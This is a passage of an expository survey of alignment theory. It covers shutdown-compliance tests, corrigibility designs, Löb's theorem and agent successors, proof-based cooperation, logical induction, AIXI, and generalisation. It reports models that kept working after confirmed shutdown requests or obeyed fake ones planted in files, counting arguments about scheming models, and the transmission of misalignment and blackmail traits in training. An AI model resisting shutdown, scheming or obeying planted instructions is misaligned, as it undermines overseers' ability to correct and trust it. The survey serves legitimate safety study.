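Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming tasks and gave each model a tool to check whether a request carried its operator's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

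The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature tool, and another in which they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature tool | Failed to comply, without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
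| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the tool, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for fake ones. A model that cannot tell who is asking must risk either ignoring a genuine request or obeying a fake one. Even with the tool, 61% of the failures in sessions with real developers came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish the task first. When a request included a warning that the budget was nearly gone, Kimi took it as a reason to hurry.

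These results are weak evidence for the theorems, because a model that doubts a request may keep working even if it has no preference about its own survival.

### Obedience as a separate goal

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, revisits the off-switch game without relying on uncertainty to make the agent obey. The agent has five separate reward functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Their weights differ so much that no amount of task reward can make up for disobedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for utilities of this kind, in which some goods outweigh any quantity of others.

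Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the game, even if it and the human each see only part of the situation. Another theorem covers longer periods and agents that create other agents. If each head has a mean squared error of at most ε and the agent's plans are within ε of the best, the probability of breaking any safety requirement stays below a limit, and people still benefit overall.

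The assumption about errors is hard to satisfy. Suppose the head for obedience is wrong by 10 in one situation out of 10,000 and perfect in all the others. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, but that one situation could be a real emergency. Carey's sign error would violate the assumption. Nayebi recognises that learning accurate heads is the main remaining problem, and that the risk of reward hacking now depends on how well the training data covers the situations that matter.

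### From proofs to designs

The DReST reward function is the clearest case of a shutdown theorem leading to a new design. Thornley identified the conditions that make an agent interfere with the shutdown button, chose one to give up, and helped build DReST to train agents to violate it. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem led to two smaller changes, a corrected version of Sarsa and altered code in Rainbow, both for research.

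Utility indifference mainly influenced later theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite its limits as a reason for modelling the human's decision as information, and Orseau and Armstrong moved from compensating the agent to overriding its actions. Nayebi's agent has not been built. None of this work shows that a company has trained a released model to defer because of the off-switch theorem. In the tests on current models, the biggest improvements came from clearer instructions and a way to check signatures, neither of which depends on a theorem about the agent's goals.

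## Ideal reasoners: trust in one's own proofs and universal learning

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to build other agents only if those agents would also obey shutdown commands. To meet that requirement, an agent has to predict how its successors will reason, as does an AI system that rewrites its own code. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They considered agents that act only on proof and found that a theorem from the 1950s was an obstacle to solving it.

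### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can express claims about its own proofs, because a number can encode a proof. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". A reasoner that trusts its own proofs would like to prove □P → P, or "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that Peano arithmetic, or any consistent system that extends it, can prove □P → P only when it can prove P.

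Suppose that the system does prove □P → P. Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves, and it yields a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L and "L has a proof" together imply P, so P has a proof too.
3. Since □P → P, P is true.
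4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, then P. That is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and P follows.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that the system never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that it is consistent. A system that could prove its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, and this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The successor problem

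Suppose a program controls the valves on a gas pipeline, and opens a valve only if it can prove that the pressure will never exceed a safe limit. It could hand control to a faster program with the same rule and the same axioms. Before it does, it has to prove that the pressure will stay within the limit whichever valves the successor opens.

The first program can prove that if its successor opens valve 7, there is a proof that opening it is safe. It then needs to prove that if such a proof exists, opening valve 7 is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this second claim only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. If it could prove the claim for every valve, it could prove every valve safe to open, including any that would burst the pipe. So it cannot approve the successor, even though the successor requires the same standard of proof as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called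 this the Löbian obstacle.

The first program could check the successor's proofs one at a time, but then it would gain little from having a successor. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the first agent has to vouch for any judgement the second might make.

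A program can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, PA+1 be PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with an added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Suppose PA proves that the pressure in a simulated pipeline never exceeds the limit, but at some moment it does. PA could then also prove that the limit was exceeded, by calculating the pressure at that moment, so PA would be inconsistent. A program that uses PA+1 can rule this out because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can approve a successor that uses PA.

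A program that starts with PA+3 can approve one with PA+2, which can approve one with PA+1, which can approve one with PA. That last program has no consistency axioms left to give up, so it can approve only successors that use a weaker arithmetic. Starting with more consistency axioms only delays this. A system meant to improve itself many times would be able to prove less after each improvement.

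Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver's own approach might mean allowing a machine to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

Others doubted that the obstacle mattered for real AI. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. He added that an agent must assume some probabilities to prove anything about its surroundings, so these proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. AI systems built since support his first point, because nobody trains a language model to act only on proof.

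*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve their successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

The obstacle also affects logics that don't involve self-modification. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once an agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

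In the forum thread announcing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one commenter granted that solving the problem might not bring anyone closer to a safe AI. The commenter still thought it worth working on, because researchers can check whether their proof works when the problem is precise.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets, say, 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theorists generally expect two rational players to defect.

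Now suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s, researchers described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

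*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they could equally well both defect. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if P has a proof, then P is true (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that the two programs cooperate.

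The pipeline program was stuck because it could not prove □P → P for statements P about its successor's decisions. FairBot is written so that □P → P is provable, and P then follows by Löb's theorem.

The argument also works when the two programs differ. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". Their code ensures that □A → B and □B → A, so a proof of "A and B" would make both true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The programs can be written in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as they have enough axioms in common.

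FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it misses the chance to score 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives each program's score.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an extra comment | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
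|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with exact copies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot has to use PA+1 for its second condition. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA contains no proof that this program will cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

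Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one of these programs is the best possible, and ran into several obstacles. Their main proofs also place no limit on how long a program can search for a proof. A real program must stop searching at some point, perhaps before it finds the one it needs.

Andrew Critch addressed this limitation in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch used it to show that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to some length still cooperate if that length is large enough. This is possible because a proof that refers to the limit can be much shorter than the limit. For example, a limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write. But checking every proof of up to a million characters would take far longer than any computer could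 run, so the result shows that bounded programs can cooperate but doesn't give a practical way to build them.

A program that needs less computation cooperates with a small probability without looking at its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent's code and copies its choice. The randomness stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these programs can also cooperate with proof-based ones. Researchers still use FairBot as a starting point. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation for agents whose policies depend on each other's code.

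### Probabilities for mathematical claims

If probabilities are to replace proofs, an agent needs probabilities for claims that it has not had time to prove. Standard probability theory does not supply them, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement implies this, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not calculated the digit would reasonably give a 7 a probability of 10%.

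*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time exploits it. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

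*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compactly states the main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists for every such deductive process. The algorithm lists all the permitted traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one big trader, with smaller stakes for later traders. Each day it looks for prices at which the big trader can make at most a tiny profit.

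Most of the guarantees are proved by describing a trader who would get rich if the guarantee failed. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes too long to run. If the three outputs have prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out $1 on whichever is correct. No trader can make this profit again and again, so over a series of such questions the sum of the three prices must approach $1, even while the answers remain unknown. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle down.

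If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a claim, its price may touch $0 or $1 on some days, but it cannot settle at either. If the price kept falling towards $0, a trader could buy one share for under 50 cents, another for under 25 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total while holding more and more shares that might each pay $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) argues that a simple market in which shares pay out only on proof would handle these claims badly, because shares in the claim and in its negation would never pay. The paper calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on this kind of uncertainty.

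Logical inductors also avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. An example is the claim "today's price for this claim is below 80 cents". Traders buy if the price is lower, because the claim is then true, and sell if it is higher, because the claim is then false. Over a series of such claims, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no permitted trader can tell which side it will fall on.

The results about self-trust are the most relevant to the successor problem. A logical inductor's estimate of a quantity today comes to match what it expects its own estimate to be at a later date. It also comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, however fast that length grows from day to day. It does not become certain that the axioms are consistent in general, which Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving. An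 agent could therefore gain confidence in its own reasoning from experience when proof could not provide it. But a logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so another theory would have to explain how an agent should use them to choose a successor.

These guarantees hold in the limit and give no useful deadline. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable claim. If a program could, one could find out whether any claim is provable by searching for a proof while checking the claim's price against the calculated deadlines for 90% confidence, 99% and so on. If the claim is provable, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, the price will settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But no program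 can decide for every claim whether it is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### What MIRI did next

Logical induction influenced how some MIRI researchers thought about agents, but MIRI did not publicly give it as the reason for a change of plan. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Abram Demski lists an essay that others might see as just an explanation of logical induction. He thinks the essay points to "an important shift in perspective", and presents a research agenda on how machines might learn norms as a clearer statement of it.

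*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that remained. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical object. These problems include trust in successors and uncertainty about mathematics.

By then, MIRI had moved much of its effort elsewhere. It described 2017 as a transitional year, in which it took on projects that involved far more programming. One aim was to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. In December 2020, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very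 capable AI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI was scaling this work back and belatedly announced the journal version of Critch's theorem.

Soares was judging only the mostly unpublished work begun in 2017, not logical induction or the rest of MIRI's research on agents, which continued. The 2020 statement describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world, as some of the year's most interesting public work. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment.

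### AIXI

*Embedded Agency* criticises traditional models in which an agent stands outside its environment and acts on it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is perhaps the most ambitious of these models. It considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and drops those that do not fit what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across the remaining environments. No computer can run AIXI, but many researchers regarded it as a standard for measuring real agents.

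Hutter hoped to prove that AIXI was optimal in some strong sense. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* outlines several routes to such a proof, as well as the option of regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. He proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments.

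The intelligence score and AIXI's behaviour both depend on the programming language used to measure program length. For prediction alone, changing the language does little harm, because it adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The chosen policy gets only every third bit right, so its average reward is about 1/3 per step. The dogmatic prior puts 10/11 of the starting weight on a fictitious world that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows this policy but gives no further reward once AIXI deviates, and the other 1/11 on the usual mixture of environments.

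- Following the policy is worth about 1/3 in either case.
- Deviating is worth at most 10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.09.

AIXI therefore follows the policy. While it does so, the fictitious world and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so nothing AIXI sees can change their weights. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, and it does worse than guessing by coin toss. AIXI would deviate only if it expected the policy to earn less than about 0.1. An agent that cared only about the next reward would also deviate, since most of the punishment comes after that reward.

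Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this setting, which makes the criterion worthless. For example, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that turns left on its first move and 0 forever to any other. A policy that starts by turning right does worse there than one that always turns left, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment. The same construction works for any two policies, with the rewards depending on the action taken at the first point where they differ.

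The intelligence score also depends on the choice of language. Under some languages, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible, and an AIXI built with one language can score almost as low as possible when the measure uses another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that relies on proofs, from taking any action.

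Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one that a defender of AIXI could use to exclude them. One attempt looked for the languages that others can simulate with the shortest programs, but it failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require that programs can be translated to and from a reference language with few extra bits. In the example above, a program in the ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating the other way takes more bits for a complicated policy, but not many for a simple one. Someone also still has to choose the reference language.

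### What replaced the old claims

Leike and Hutter wrote that no nontrivial, objective optimality result for AIXI remained, and that AIXI had to be seen as a relative theory of intelligence. This is unusually clear evidence that a theorem changed a conclusion, because Hutter had published the earlier claims himself. Some of his results survived. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it actually follows, and it still does well in environments where an agent can get from any state to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead.

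| Standard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Highest intelligence score | The winner depends on the programming language |
| Strong asymptotic optimality: the agent's prospects approach the best available in every computable environment | No policy meets it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality: the same, but only on average over time | AIXI fails, but an agent with added exploration succeeds |
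| Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap from the best available goes to zero | Thompson sampling meets it |

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI met the strong asymptotic standard. Laurent Orseau showed before 2015 that it fails even the weak one. It fails because it does not explore enough. It starts collecting rewards before it knows much, so its initial biases can last forever.

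Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores by drawing an environment at random according to the agent's current weights. The agent acts for a while as if that environment were real, updates the weights, and draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proved that the agent's value approaches the optimum in mean for any countable class of environments, including the class of computable ones.

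In the bit-prediction example, about one draw in eleven gives an environment without the punishment. The chance that 50 draws in a row all give the environment with the punishment is (10/11)⁵⁰, which is under 1%. Once the agent draws an environment without it, the agent tries to predict every bit. The first reward after it deviates proves that the punishment was imaginary, so the dogma no longer constrains the agent.

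If the punishment had been real, the agent would have lost all its future rewards. It would still be optimal by the theorem's definition, which compares the agent with the best any policy could do from its present situation. Once the delivery robot has fallen down the stairs, for example, no policy can earn anything, so whatever the robot does is optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also bounds the total reward lost since the beginning, but only for environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

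The agent that meets the weak standard has the same weakness. To meet the standard, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubted that this was a good definition of optimal behaviour, and left open what a better one would be.

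## Theorems about training and what networks learn

The guarantees for AIXI and logical inductors are about ideal learners that nobody can run, not the neural networks that developers train. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the network does well on a set of examples. Developers hope that the network will also generalise, meaning that it will do well on examples it has not seen. Generalisation matters for alignment because people can check a model's behaviour only in the situations they have tried.

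### A bound that is true but useless

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced uniform convergence in 1971, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) calls it the earliest and most popular tool for proving generalisation. A simple version extends Hoeffding's inequality, which limited the error in the ramp's measured blockage rate, to many measurements at once. Suppose a program tries N rules for sorting photos on n labelled photos and keeps the best one. The chance that at least one rule's error rate on those photos is more than ε away from its true error rate is at most N times the limit for a single rule, or 2Ne^(−2nε²). If we set that chance to 5%, the largest gap is

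ε = √((ln N + ln 40) / (2n))

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 photos, ε is about 0.023, so whichever rule the program keeps, its true error rate is probably within 2.3 percentage points of its measured error rate.

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 photos, ε is about 14.9, so the theorem guarantees only that the two error rates differ by at most 1,490 percentage points, which is true of any two error rates. Bringing the guarantee down to 5 points would take more than four billion photos.

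Theorists had subtler measures of a network's capacity than its number of parameters, but an experiment made it unlikely that these could save the bound. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Ordinary training, with its settings unchanged, fitted the random labels perfectly. Because these labels were unrelated to the photos, the error rate on new photos was 90%, the same as guessing. Yet the same kinds of network generalise well when the labels are real. A bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of photos has to cover both cases, so it must allow a gap of 90 percentage points between the error rates on training photos and new ones.

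Many people had credited good generalisation to regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the random-label experimenters found that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that in some settings a bound fails even if it covers only the networks that training actually produces, rather than every network it could produce. In a simplified version of their linear example, each image has one useful number, +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 10,000 numbers of random noise whose squares add up to about 200. The classifier learns from 100 images by adding up the cat images and subtracting the dog images. To classify an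 image, it multiplies each number in the image by the matching number in this total and sums the results.

| Image | Useful part | Noise part | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 100 | about 200 | about 300 |
| New | 100 | about 0, give or take 20 | about 100 |
| From the training set, with the noise reversed | 100 | about −200 | about −100 |

The classifier almost never errs on new images, but it gets all 100 reversed images wrong, and those are as likely a sample as the original 100. A uniform bound has to hold for every classifier that training might produce, on nearly every sample that might be drawn. It therefore has to allow for a classifier with an error rate of 100% on the sample and almost 0% overall.

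The theorem covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions. In this example, the classifier does better overall than on the sample, which would not be a problem in practice. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also notes that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

No single theory has replaced it. The most useful successors weight the possible networks instead of treating them alike. If someone gives a network a share P of the total weight before seeing the data, ln(1/P) replaces ln N in the formula. For example, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes can have a weight of 2^−8,000, which limits the gap to about 24 points on 50,000 photos. Dziugaite and Roy got similar, meaningful bounds for small image networks in 2017, and Lotfi and colleagues later did so for language models. These bounds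 certify a network after training but don't explain why training finds networks that compress well. In August 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* still described a puzzle: "Our learning algorithm does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well."

### Counting schemers

A dispute about deceptive AI raised the same question of how to weight the possibilities. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers "schemers", models that behave well in training because they want power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model this motive, since a model that misbehaved would be retrained, but relatively few goals would make a model behave well because it wants what its developers want. So many more schemers than honest models seem to fit the training data.

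This is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* describes such arguments as inferring that if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Turner's theorems about power-seeking count reward functions in a similar way. Carlsmith distinguished a strict version, in which the count determines the probability, from a hazy one, in which the number of ways to get a schemer is only a reason to take the possibility seriously. He relied more on the hazy version, and put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that were capable of it and trained by ordinary methods.

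Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. There are 1,024 possible images made of ten black or white pixels. If each image has one of two labels and a network sees the labels for 100 images, 2^924 rules fit those labels, and fewer than one in 10¹⁴⁰ of these rules gets even 90% of the other images right. Anyone who gave each rule an equal chance would expect a trained network to do no better on new images than a coin toss. Real networks do far better, so Belrose and Pope concluded that such counts are no evidence about what training produces. Turner, who had seen a draft, came to a similar view.

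Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said that arguments about scheming had received too little direct attention. One critic of the essay agreed that the strict version was very weak, because it assumes that every goal is equally likely. The critic thought the hazy version was weak evidence too.

Another commenter objected that overfitting looks avoidable only in hindsight, arguing that people worked hard to find methods that generalise and that nobody has yet found the equivalent for scheming. The objection has some merit, but the random-label experiments count against it, because the networks generalised on real labels even without the techniques meant to prevent overfitting.

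A better reply is that Belrose and Pope are wrong to count rules. Suppose we instead count programs, and give a program of k bits a weight of 2^−k, as AIXI does. A simple rule that fits the 100 training labels might need 50 bits. A program could also store a table of labels for all 1,024 images, but only one table in 2^100 matches the training labels. The matching tables together weigh at most 2^−100, so the simple rule outweighs them by a factor of at least 2^50, or about a million billion. On this count, we should expect networks to generalise.

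It is much less clear what this count implies about schemers. Picking out one of a million long-term goals takes about 20 extra bits, which cancels the advantage of there being a million of them. Whether schemers are more likely then depends on whether the reasoning that leads from an arbitrary goal to good behaviour in training is shorter than a description of what the developers want. Nobody has measured either length, or proved that training weights networks by program length. The reply therefore defends counting as a method, but the count no longer shows that schemers are more likely.

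### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a language model generate data that seemed unrelated to one of its traits, then trained another model on that data. In one version, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), developers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

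Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In the theorem, the teacher and the student start with identical parameters. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it mentions cats. The student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot raise the loss that the teacher's step lowered, and will lower it unless the two steps are at right angles.

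The proof is short for a student that minimises squared error. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs have moved by JΔ, so the student's step is αJᵀJΔ, where α is a small positive number. Multiplying the two steps together gives

Δ · αJᵀJΔ = α|JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, and that direction is downhill for the teacher's loss.

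For instance, suppose a teacher and a student network each have two parameters, p and q, which start at 0. Each network's preference for cats is p + q, and its output is 2p − q. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves it to p = 0.1 and q = 0.1, which changes its output from 0 to 0.1. The student is then trained only to match that output. One training step, with a step size of 0.5, moves the student to p = 0.1 and q = −0.05. This raises its preference for cats from 0 to 0.05, even though its training data contained nothing about cats.

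Now suppose the student started from a different network, whose number output is p − 2q. Training it on the same target gives p = 0.05 and q = −0.1, which lowers its fondness for cats by 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the teacher and student to share a starting point.

Real training involves thousands of steps, and students usually see sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the theorem does not cover the experiments on language models, which could easily have turned out otherwise. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was trained on number sequences written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. In another, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The experimenters removed numbers with unpleasant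 associations, such as 666, from its number sequences, yet the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters, were an exception. Cloud and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, to which they added three meaningless outputs. The teacher was trained on the digits, while the student was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of the digits correctly. A student that started from different parameters did not learn to recognise them.

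These results fit the theorem well, but it remains unclear how general the effect is in language models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers found it in another, Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original network fixed. If that is right, the effect depends on something that is not part of the theorem. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the first experiments hard to interpret.

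### Filtering or changing the teacher

Companies often train new models on text written by older ones and filter out the bad examples. Cloud and colleagues warned that filtering may not be enough to stop a new model from picking up a trait of the older one, because the text can carry the trait in patterns that have no visible connection to it. They advised developers not to rely only on whether the data looks harmless.

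Later work at Google DeepMind supports the warning but not necessarily the explanation. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate good replies. In a version of Gemini that had gone through SFT only, they examined three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For the last two, they found small sets of training prompts whose removal did not eliminate the trait, but having a different model write the replies to those prompts did.

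So a developer who finds an inherited trait may do better to change the teacher than to delete examples. Engels and Nanda also suggest giving the teacher a desirable behaviour first and letting the student inherit it. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they consider, and another is that some examples show the trait too mildly for the filter to catch. They do not yet know which features of the data carry the traits, so the advice is based more on their experiments than on the theorem.

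### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded replies more likely, and with them whatever else those replies happen to share. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for this. Let s be the amount of some trait in a reply, and let ω be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

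E[ωs] − E[s]

where E is the average over the model's replies before the step. This is the covariance of ω and s. (A second term appears if the score of a given reply can itself change, as it may when researchers measure the trait inside the network.) Biologists know the result as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

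Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems and sometimes adds an apology. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct reply by 1.2 and that of each wrong reply by 0.8.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an apology | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Correct, no apology | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, with an apology | 0.20 | 0.16 |
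| Wrong, no apology | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Apologies rise from 50% to 52% of replies, just because correct replies contained more of them.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with half a billion parameters, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a hint, another person's suggested answer. The reward again depended only on correctness. The share of correct hints varied from 10% to 90% across runs. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test, and the formula's estimates closely matched the measured rise in this behavior. This makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and copying a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate.

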